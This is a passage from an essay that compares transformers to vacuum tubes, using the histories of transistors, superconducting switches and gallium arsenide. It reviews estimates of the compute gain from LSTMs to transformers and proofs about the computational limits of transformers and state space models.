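| | IBM 709 (tubes) | IBM 7090 (transistors) |
|---|---|---|
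| Parts in the arithmetic unit | 2,000 tubes, 14,500 diodes | 20,000 transistors |
| Memory access | 12 microseconds | 2.18 microseconds |
| Multiplication, whole numbers | 190 microseconds | 27.8 microseconds |
| Addition, decimal fractions | 84 microseconds | 14.6 microseconds |
| Price of processor | $500,000 | $707,500 |
| Price of 32,768-word memory | $940,000 | $950,000 |
| Price of typical system | $2.63 million | $2.90 million |
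| Power at the Livermore laboratory | 134 kilowatts | 28 kilowatts |

A customer who moved from the 709 to the 7090 could keep almost all of their software. IBM told customers that every instruction worked the same way and only its timing differed. There were a few exceptions, such as instructions for the magnetic drum, which the 7090 lacked. These only switched on a warning indicator. But the 7090's arithmetic unit had ten transistors for every tube in the 709's, so IBM had done more than swap one part for the other. Engineers had also been replacing tubes with semiconductors piecemeal before they eliminated tubes altogether. The 709's diodes, which let current through in only one direction, were already small semiconductor crystals.

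Some of the 7090's extra speed came from its memory. In both machines, an addition takes two memory cycles, one to fetch the instruction and one to fetch the number. The 709's memory cycle is 12 microseconds, so an addition takes 24, while the 7090's is 2.18, so an addition takes 4.36, the time BRL gives. The gain in addition speed therefore matches the gain in memory speed. Both memories stored data in tiny magnetic rings. Transistor circuits drove the rings in the 7090, so transistors probably account for part of the gain, but these figures don't show how much.

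The transistor processor cost 41% more than the tube one, but it was worth it because the complete system cost only 10% more and did arithmetic five to seven times as fast. That is about 4.5 to 6.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar, or about 3.6 times using CERN's lower estimate of the speed-up. According to Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090*, the 7090 cost a third more than the tube-based 709, which would still leave a large gain.

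Livermore had both the 709 and the 7090, so its power figures are a useful check on IBM's advertising. (The survey swaps the 709's kilowatts and kilovolt-amperes, and the table corrects this.) Including 22 kilowatts of air conditioning for each machine, total power fell by 68%, close to the 70% that IBM promised. The reliability reports were mixed. General Electric's missile department reported an average of 110 hours between errors in the summer of 1960, while in the first half of July Livermore's 7090 worked properly for only 110 of the 150 hours a week that its operators tried to use it.

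The military was again an early customer. IBM designed the 7090 in a hurry to meet the requirements of the contractor Sylvania, according to Computer History Wiki. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 30th* lists a missile early-warning system and the Mercury and Gemini space flights among its uses.

The transistor succeeded with four things in its favour: a limit on what tubes could do, a good fit with existing machines and programs, a manufacturing process with decades of improvement ahead of it, and buyers who would pay early. Many other explanations could fit a single success just as well, so devices that failed make a better test.

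### Superconducting switches at IBM

Certain metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. In the late 1950s General Electric, IBM and others tried to build computers from the cryotron, a superconducting wire with another wire coiled around it. A small change in the coil's current stops the straight wire from superconducting, so the pair works as a switch. Mody (2016), a historian of technology, reports that by 1961 General Electric had a working cryotron memory at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits. The company gave up on cryotrons about a year later. One participant said he "could see the end of cryotrons" once he understood how well silicon circuits would work in large arrays at room temperature.

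IBM tried again with a different superconducting switch, the Josephson junction, which has a very thin insulator between two superconductors. Electrons tunnel through the insulator without resistance until a current or magnetic field pushes the junction into a resistive state. Juri Matisoo at IBM showed in 1966 that the junction could switch in less than a nanosecond. The research grew into a programme that employed about 125 people at its peak and cost some $20 million a year. The National Security Agency, which hoped to break Soviet codes with a faster computer, paid about a quarter of the cost.

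Hayakawa's *Josephson computer technology* (1986) reports that the junctions themselves switched in less than 10 trillionths of a second and gave off about a thousandth as much heat as semiconductor devices. The low heat mattered at least as much as the speed. Signals travelling through the wiring took up more than 40% of each cycle in a conventional computer, so even infinitely fast switches would have made it at most two and a half times as fast. To do better, designers had to shorten the wires by packing the chips closer together, and silicon chips gave off too much heat for that.

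In 1980 IBM asked the physicist Emerson Pugh to predict how far silicon would improve over the following 15 years and whether Josephson junctions could overtake it. His committee estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. It also found that manufacturers had shrunk silicon circuits without the heat problems everyone had expected. Of the 15 members of a later task force, 12 voted to cancel the Josephson programme, but it got a new director, Joseph Logue, and two more years. After a second study by Pugh found an even smaller advantage, IBM ended the programme on 23 September 1983.

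Some of the trouble came from fitting the Josephson junction into a computer. Once a junction has switched to its resistive state, it stays there until the current stops, so the power supply has to turn off and on every cycle. If it does this too quickly, some junctions fail to reset. IBM also struggled to build a fast memory, and the whole machine had to sit in liquid helium. Manufacturing was hard too because, as Mody points out, the metals that suit Josephson junctions don't grow their own insulating oxide as readily as silicon does.

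Logue thought bad management had made it impossible to judge the technology. Hayakawa, who ran a Japanese laboratory's Josephson project, blamed part of the difficulty on IBM's soft lead alloys and recommended niobium. These objections were reasonable in 1986, but a Japanese government programme that ran until 1989 reached the same conclusion as IBM, so IBM's mistakes are less likely to have been the main problem.

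An early buyer wasn't enough, since the National Security Agency had been paying for a decade. The bigger problem was that silicon didn't reach its expected limit in time. Even IBM's Robert Keyes, who later became known for dismissing rivals to the transistor, wrote in 1975 that superconducting devices appeared to be "the most likely candidate" for a much larger, faster computer.

IBM did adopt a different switch in the early 1990s, when it moved its products from bipolar transistors to MOSFETs, which control a current with the voltage on an insulated electrode. Mody credits Carl Anderson, a veteran of the Josephson programme, with helping IBM make that change and so avoid bankruptcy. MOSFETs are made of silicon, so chipmakers could use most of what they had learned over the previous thirty years.

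### Gallium arsenide in the Cray-3

Seymour Cray, who had designed the world's fastest computers for much of his career, wanted the Cray-3 to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. For its logic he chose gallium arsenide chips, in which electrons move about five times as fast as in silicon, according to the case study *Vitesse Semiconductor Corporation*. In the Computer History Museum's account, *Smaller and Faster*, he chose them because he was unwilling to follow other designers in combining many slower processors. He packed more than a thousand chips into each four-cubic-inch module, and the machine was very difficult to manufacture.

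Cray delivered a Cray-3 to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado on 24 May 1993. NCAR's *Cray Computer Corporation* describes its clock as the fastest of any supercomputer then available. The museum says the centre soon took the machine out of service because it was unreliable, but NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* says it was used from October 1993 to March 1995, when Cray's company went bankrupt. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the company eventually got the machine working but then found no buyers, because government money for supercomputers had dried up after the Cold War.

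The lack of buyers is only part of the explanation. More fundamentally, the gallium arsenide transistors Cray chose were ahead of silicon at the time but had less room to improve. Electrons speed up more easily in gallium arsenide than in silicon, but their top speed in a strong electric field is about the same in both. Very small transistors have strong fields, so the advantage shrinks as transistors get smaller. TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, gives this as a reason why silicon would catch up at a fraction of the cost. It adds that gallium arsenide circuits could in practice use only one of the two complementary types of transistor that let silicon circuits save power.

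Gallium arsenide did not become the standard material for computer chips, but it handles radio signals very well. The engineer Fred Schindler recalls people joking that it would always be the technology of the future. Mobile phones then created a large market for it, and manufacturers now make billions of gallium arsenide chips a year.

### How well the analogy carries over to neural networks

Comparing the transformer to a vacuum tube involves several claims, and some are much stronger than others.

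One argument for a successor to the transformer is that transformers are approaching a limit. Anyone could calculate the limit for tubes with a single division. Transformers have known constraints, since attention takes a lot of compute on long texts and the number of layers is fixed, but nobody has found a point at which extra compute stops lowering the loss. A successor could still replace them while they are improving, as happened with tube computers, which were improving quickly when engineers abandoned them. A new part only has to make the next improvement cheaper than the old part would. A more serious objection is that predictions of a limit can be wrong. Experts at IBM expected silicon to run into trouble and were wrong for decades, and anyone who bets on a new architecture because transformers must soon stall is making the same kind of forecast. A better reason to switch would be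 that the new design already performs better with the same compute, which developers can measure.

The claim that a new part could fit into the existing system is well supported. An attention layer takes in a list of vectors and returns another list of the same size. Many other kinds of layer can do that, so developers can keep their training text, their loss function and most of their code. They can even replace some attention layers and keep others, much as the 709 combined tubes with crystal diodes. Parameters trained for attention are mostly useless in a different kind of layer, whereas a program for the 709 ran on the 7090. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because developers regularly train new models from scratch anyway and can also train a new network to imitate an old one.

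The analogy is most useful for showing how much a new technology's room for improvement matters. The small language model in the earlier example took 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train. If half of these are additions and half multiplications, at IBM's speeds for numbers with decimal fractions, a 709 would need about 480 million years and a 7090 about 80 million. Replacing tubes with transistors was therefore not nearly enough to make language models possible, which took decades of shrinking the transistors. The transformer has a similar history on a smaller scale. It was a better translation system in 2017 and became far more valuable when developers trained much larger versions.

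This improvement came from chips and money, whereas an architecture has no factory process that gets better every year. Still, a better scaling exponent would act like a steeper learning curve for as long as it lasted. A lead can also shrink, as gallium arsenide's did, so developers need to watch how a new architecture's advantage changes as models grow.

Early funding should be easier to find than for hardware. Testing a new layer in a small model doesn't require a production line or liquid helium, and the layer would have natural first uses, such as very long recordings or devices with little memory. But a cautious committee could refuse to fund the large training run needed to show a gain that depends on scale, much as most of IBM's task force voted against Josephson junctions. Researchers can reduce the risk by training models of several sizes and extrapolating, although Pugh's committee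 also extrapolated and couldn't reach a clear answer in 1980.

The analogy is weakest as an argument for new kinds of reasoning. A 709 with enough time and memory could compute anything a 7090 could, whereas a new architecture also affects what training is likely to find. Supporters can reply, citing the 480 million years, that a large enough difference in speed amounts to a new ability, but this is an argument for cheaper computing. A better reply is that an architecture can change more than a switch can, so hardware history sets no upper limit on the gain, though it sets no lower limit either. IBM could check a 7090 by running a 709 program and comparing the answers, but two networks with the same loss may have learned different things, and developers have to test them on many tasks to find out.

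## How large the leap from recurrent networks to transformers was

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the only completed change of architecture in language models that researchers have measured closely. Their estimates of the resulting reduction in training compute range from about sevenfold to several hundredfold. The estimates vary partly because the gain seems to grow with the size of the training run, and partly because they rely on patchy data and long extrapolations.

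### Early comparisons

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text and plotted their loss against the number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as transformers of the same size, but they fell behind on later tokens. An LSTM's fixed-size memory would produce this pattern. Because the gap between the designs depends on the length of the texts, later estimates of it are hard to compare.

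Kaplan and colleagues matched models by parameter count rather than compute, so their curves don't give a compute-equivalent gain. The LSTM result was still unusual, because changing a transformer's depth, width or number of attention heads at a fixed parameter count moved the loss by only a few per cent.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with transformers by compute, though on audio. The networks were trained on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next moments of a recording. Both designs had the same floor on loss and differed only in how quickly they approached it. Loss above the floor fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving it took 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. Small LSTMs, however, did better than small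 transformers.

### Sevenfold or sixtyfold

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both become more effective by a constant percentage each year. In their preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Extending a trend of this kind from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that later papers quote, but Ho and colleagues caution that nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

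Small errors in such a rate compound into large ones. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months gives about 17-million-fold.

To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues multiplied the loss of transformers by a constant factor in their fit. The loss of the 103 transformers in the sample was 4.6% lower than the fit predicted for other designs with the same size, data and year. This reduction is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

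Later authors, including Gundlach and colleagues, credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of about 60-fold. That number probably comes from the same passage, which cites Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. The older system was a recurrent network, but the difference also reflects three years of other improvements. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is sevenfold. It may be too low for large models, since a constant factor on the loss cannot represent a change of exponent. Ho and colleagues also tried laws with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time, and these fitted almost as well, so the data can't show whether the exponent changed.

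*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain between those two estimates, at 20- to 50-fold, using the translation results in Vaswani and colleagues' original transformer paper. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best rival considered, a ratio of 23. The larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and performed about as well as a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. The upper figure is on the high side because that system was an ensemble of several networks, and its total includes the compute used to train them all. The networks were also convolutional, so the comparison is weak evidence about the gain over LSTMs.

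### Training the old designs again

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the vectors before each step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
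| Rotary position encoding instead of the original kind | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside the small networks | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05-fold |

Even these modest gains overlap. If four of the changes were independent, the combined loss from undoing them should have been a factor of 3.55, but it was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

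Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed to reach the same loss 7.9-fold. Three other changes were not tested, but published estimates put their savings at twofold for mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters on each token, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying all four figures gives 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

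To look for the missing gains, they trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs, each with a single recurrent layer, with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The transformers' advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at a lower loss. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer built much as in 2017 and 0.093 for the modern one, so most of the improvement came with the switch to attention. Extending the curves gives the 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute, and a 352-fold gain at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

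Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value grew with scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase training data about as quickly as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Including another 2.6-fold gain from changes that help equally at every scale, they reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of that total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times as large as this total.

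### Why the gain grows with compute

Setting the LSTM's loss above the floor at compute $C$, which is $aC^{-\alpha}$, equal to the transformer's at compute $C/f$, which is $b(C/f)^{-\beta}$, gives the same formula for the gain as before:

$$f = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, $a$ = 39.7, α = 0.067, $b$ = 86.2 and β = 0.093, with a floor of 1.9. The exponent of $C$ is therefore 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The gains in the table are calculated from these rounded values, so they differ slightly from the published gains.

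| Compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7.24 | 7.23 | 1.0 |
| 10¹⁴ | 6.48 | 6.20 | 2.0 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.09 | 94 |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 |

From 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, the difference in loss between the transformer and the LSTM stays near 0.6, while the gain in compute rises almost fiftyfold. The transformer's lead in prediction is roughly constant, but an LSTM would need more and more compute to close it.

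The first two rows show how a small test can mislead. With 10¹³ FLOP, a researcher would have seen no difference between the designs. With 10¹⁴, the transformer would have looked about as useful as moving the rescaling step, and nobody would have guessed that on a large run the transformer would help as much as using hundreds of times more compute.

Sanderson and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they tested two forms of attention that use fewer computing resources. In a model with about 50 million parameters, the two forms were 0.67 and 0.52 times as efficient as ordinary attention, but at 110 million parameters they were 0.93 and 0.96 times as efficient. Small tests can also overstate the value of an improvement. Three improvements that they classed as equally useful at every scale gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. These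 results only hint at a trend, because they come from two model sizes and short training runs.

A gain of this kind becomes easier to notice as budgets grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. By then, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. But someone would still have to try the idea at a reasonable size, which is less likely if it has already failed a small test.

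### How far to trust the numbers

The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Their 2023 estimate extends the curves nearly five orders of magnitude further, to LSTMs that nobody has trained. If the true difference between the exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller than they measured, the total of 3,360-fold could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold. They reply that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in every variation they tried, which is a more robust finding than the total.

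The speech results also suggest that the gain grows with compute, but more slowly than for text. With Droppo and Elibol's exponents, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.4, compared with 1.9 for text. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the gain would grow about sixfold instead of 25-fold. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study of translation that found little difference between transformers and mixed LSTM–transformer models in how loss falls with more data.

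The LSTM baseline may also be too weak. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and tested an LSTM with two recurrent layers, which did worse at every size. But they acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and that a similar effort might have improved the LSTM's exponent. Their LSTM followed a 2017 recipe in which the training signal travels back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could draw on up to 128. This favors the transformer, but the 128-token limit favors the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers gain their advantage later in a text. It isn't clear which matters more. The result applies to the LSTM of the 2010s and not to recurrence in general, since *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern recurrent design can reach a lower loss than a transformer for the same compute.

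Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different objection to Ho and colleagues' method, which is that laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with weaker algorithms compensate with more data, the fit underestimates how much data helps and attributes too much progress to the passage of time. One sign of this is that the fitted exponent for data is about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in controlled experiments. The method divides yearly improvement by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests, as a first guess, that the estimated annual rate of progress is about nine times too high.

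That guess is hard to accept as it stands. Dividing the growth rate by nine reduces the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold for the whole period, less than Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer alone. Whitfill calls the guess a first pass and notes that the bias would go in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, the method gave 93% in one case and 16.5% in the other. Whitfill recommends experiments as one way to avoid this problem, and Gundlach and colleagues obtained their LSTM and transformer curves from experiments.

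Those curves also suggest that much of the steady progress in Ho and colleagues' data came from a single event, the adoption of transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imagines that developers adopt transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. If the advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, Ho and colleagues' method records tenfold algorithmic progress over that period, even though no algorithm improved. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their evidence as conclusive against models that treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier independent of scale.

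It is less certain that the other improvements were small. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts layers give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold on large runs, with the gain growing with compute. Better data may have contributed more than the transformer or these other improvements. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the model recipe and training text of GPT-2, from 2019, with later ones and finds that the text made much more difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that data quality accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, but warns that changing some assumptions can move estimates nearly tenfold. If data did contribute this much, the transformer's share of all progress is smaller than 72%, but its advantage over the LSTM is unaffected.

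### Whether it looked like a leap at the time

Researchers in the 2010s reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. A plot of published models' perplexities by year shows no clear drop when transformers arrive. Ho and colleagues' estimate helps explain why. Cutting a loss of 3.5 by 4.6% lowers perplexity from 33 to 28, which is a good result but hard to see among models of very different sizes.

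They also tested whether progress sped up after a given date, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The halving time was markedly shorter after the start of 2017 than before it, while the other dates made little difference. That fits the arrival of the transformer, but they don't consider it strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and their data could easily fail to show a moderate one.

The size of the models changed more visibly. Comparing a 2016 LSTM with a 2018 transformer, Ho and colleagues attributed 79% of the improvement to the larger number of parameters and about 21% to better algorithms and data. This division probably understates the architecture's contribution. Transformers suited parallel chips, which gave developers a reason to build larger models, and their method includes the resulting gain in the share for parameters. The transformer also reused existing components. Translation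 researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since about 2014, and Vaswani and colleagues took the bolder step of removing the recurrence.

The result is similar on the scale that AI Impacts used for other technologies. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a 7.2-fold gain equals about seventeen months of progress and a 77-fold gain about three years. Both are well short of the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. On this scale, the transformer is closer to the step from the IBM 709 to the 7090 than to the George Washington Bridge.

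### What a comparable successor would have to show

To improve on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, a successor would need to raise the scaling exponent by the same ratio, from 0.093 to about 0.129, with the same loss floor. Its compute advantage would then grow 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in training compute. If it matched the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would need nearly twice the transformer's compute at 10¹⁷, but 3.6 times less at 10²⁰ and about 170 times less at 10²⁶, the size Forethought gives for current training runs.

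Developers couldn't distinguish this design from one that saves 3.6-fold at every size by comparing it with the transformer only at 10²⁰ FLOP. They could do so with runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, because this design's gain should rise from nothing to about sevenfold over that range. They would have to tune both this design and the transformer carefully at each size, and here the bias would probably favour the transformer, which has already had years of tuning.

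Even a 170-fold saving equals less than four years of growth in compute at the earlier rate. It would matter far more if shortages of chips, electricity or money stopped developers from sustaining that growth. New abilities would not show up in these figures, because every estimate of the 2017 switch measures how well models predict ordinary text or translate it.

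## What theory says transformers and their rivals can compute

Unlike loss curves, a mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether one architecture can do something that another cannot. Theorists have proved that a transformer can carry out only a limited kind of calculation if it answers at once, though this limit matters much less when the model writes out intermediate steps. They have also proved that a network with a fixed-size memory cannot copy texts of every length. If an unproved conjecture holds, exact attention must be slow on long texts.

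These proofs need care when applied to trained models. An impossibility proof holds for every setting of the parameters, so more training data can't overcome the limit. But it usually concerns a network of fixed size and inputs that grow without limit, and a single wrong answer counts as failure. A real model can be subject to such a limit and still be right on every input anyone gives it. A possibility proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. Many impossibility proofs also assume that certain problems are hard, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems refuted several famous assumptions of this kind.

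### One pass through the network

Theorists often measure a network's power by comparing it with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a constant number of layers, however long the input is. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow as a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. These circuits can add long lists of numbers, multiply, divide and sort.

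William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers at once. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. An attention layer computes products, exponentials, sums over all tokens and a division. A circuit with majority gates can do each of these in a few layers of gates, so a fixed number of attention layers needs only a fixed number of gate layers.

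### Tracking swaps among five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a text lists which positions to swap.

| Instruction | Row afterwards | Position of A |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 1 |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E | 2 |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A | 5 |
| Swap positions 3 and 4 | B E D C A | 5 |
| Swap positions 1 and 5 | A E D C B | 1 |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. If the first two instructions were reversed, A would be in position 2 after them instead of position 5. A lamp with a single button is much easier to track, because only the number of presses matters, and TC⁰ circuits are good at counting.

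In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by logical formulas whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. His proof uses shuffles as logic gates. To compute *x* AND *y*, he chose two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and applied the sequence "*a*, *b*, undo *a*, undo *b*", including the *a* steps only if *x* is true and the *b* steps only if *y* is true. If either statement is false, any remaining shuffles cancel out. If both are true, the right choice of *a* and *b* leaves the objects in a new order, so the final order shows whether *x* AND *y* is true.

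With five objects, the result can be part of a longer list of the same form, and this nesting can continue to any depth. With four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually leaves every object where it started, and TC⁰ circuits can track those shuffles. Any shuffle of five objects takes at most four swaps, so lists of swaps are as hard to track as lists of shuffles.

Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements in one pass.

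In practice, the limit is less restrictive than it seems. A transformer need not do the four swaps in the table in order. One part of the network can combine the first two into a single rule, "position 1 gets what was in 2, position 2 what was in 5, position 5 what was in 1", while another part combines the last two. A second round then combines the two rules. Each round halves the list, so a thousand swaps need about ten rounds and a million need about twenty. If a round took four layers, an 80-layer transformer would have enough depth for a million swaps. So when a large model loses track after a few dozen swaps, the reason is probably that training has not found the parameters for this method, rather than that the model has too few layers.

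### Adding steps by writing or looping

A chain of thought gets around the limit on depth, because once the model has written A's new position, the next step needs only that position and the next instruction. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing more steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can track the swaps and do any other task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

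In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the model writes one token recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the model uses attention to find the token from the machine's last visit there and retrieves the symbol. The proof shows that this is possible, but leaves open whether a model trained on human text would learn to use its steps so well.

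A looped transformer adds steps in another way, by passing its vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a number of loops proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough to track the swaps and to determine whether two points in a network are connected. For a thousand swaps, the number of loops is a constant multiple of about ten, while a chain of thought that follows the swaps one by one needs a thousand tokens.

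Some problems offer no such shortcut. Computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit seems to require evaluating its layers in order, and if it does, a few loops cannot replace many steps. A looped model can still run as many loops as the problem needs. Saunshi and colleagues proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that a looped transformer can imitate *T* steps of chain of thought with *T* loops. Looping therefore saves steps only when the work can be done in parallel. It also avoids reducing every intermediate result to a token, but it leaves the model no written record to refer to.

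### Why many state space models have the same limit

Recurrent networks seem the natural choice for tracking swaps, since they update a memory at every token. Many of the modern ones can't do it either. A state space model updates its memory with

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $x_t$ is the token's vector, and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ set how much of the old memory stays and how much new content enters. This update consists only of multiplications and additions, so a chip can combine many of them in parallel during training, which an LSTM's gates don't allow.

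In Mamba, a well-known state space model from 2023, $A_t$ is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the memory by a separate number and never moves content from one entry to another. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that such models, like transformers, cannot go beyond TC⁰ in one pass. Combining a thousand diagonal matrices only requires multiplying a thousand numbers for each entry, and the order of the multiplications makes no difference, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

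To escape the limit, the matrix must mix entries and depend on the token. Linear attention designs of the DeltaNet family use

$$A_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{T}$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, $k_t$ is a vector of length 1 computed from the token, and $\beta_t$ is a number. Let the memory have five entries, with a 1 in the entry for A's position and zeros elsewhere. For "swap positions 1 and 2", take $k_t = (1, -1, 0, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta_t = 2$. If the first two entries of the memory are $a$ and $b$, multiplying by the matrix subtracts $a-b$ from the first and adds it to the second:

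$$(a,\; b) \;\to\; \bigl(a-(a-b),\; b+(a-b)\bigr) = (b,\; a)$$

This exchanges the two entries and leaves the other three alone. One layer can therefore follow the list for as long as it likes.

The first versions of DeltaNet kept $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. In that range, the matrix can weaken or erase the part of the memory that lies along $k_t$, but it cannot reverse its sign, which a swap requires. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues pointed this out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2025) and extended the range to 2. This greatly expands what the layer can represent, but experiments are needed to show whether it improves a full-sized language model.

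The DeltaNet update can still be trained in parallel, because matrices can be multiplied in pairs, then the products in pairs, and so on. For 100,000 tokens, this takes about 17 rounds, whereas an LSTM needs 100,000 successive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer would have similar limits. DeltaNet fits this only loosely, because it needs a slowly growing number of rounds instead of a constant one. That small loss of parallelism lets it track swaps. Problems that need a long chain of truly dependent steps would still be out of reach in one pass. For those, developers have to choose between fast training and many steps per answer, or have the model write its steps down.

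### Copying with a fixed memory

Recurrent designs have a separate weakness, and the proof of it is short and needs no conjecture. Suppose a model reads a text, stores what it has read in a memory of $b$ bits, and must then repeat the text exactly. The memory can be in at most $2^b$ different states. If two texts leave it in the same state, the model gives the same output for both and gets at least one wrong, so it can copy at most $2^b$ texts correctly. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens there are $D^n$ texts of $n$ tokens, and therefore

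$$\text{fraction copied correctly} \le \frac{2^b}{D^n}$$

To get even half of them right, the model needs at least $n\log_2 D - 1$ bits.

For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000, each random token takes 15.6 bits, so a million-bit memory can hold about 64,000 of them. With 65,000 tokens, the model could copy less than 1 in $2^{14{,}000}$ of the possible texts. Copying goes from nearly perfect to almost certain to fail within a few per cent of the limit.

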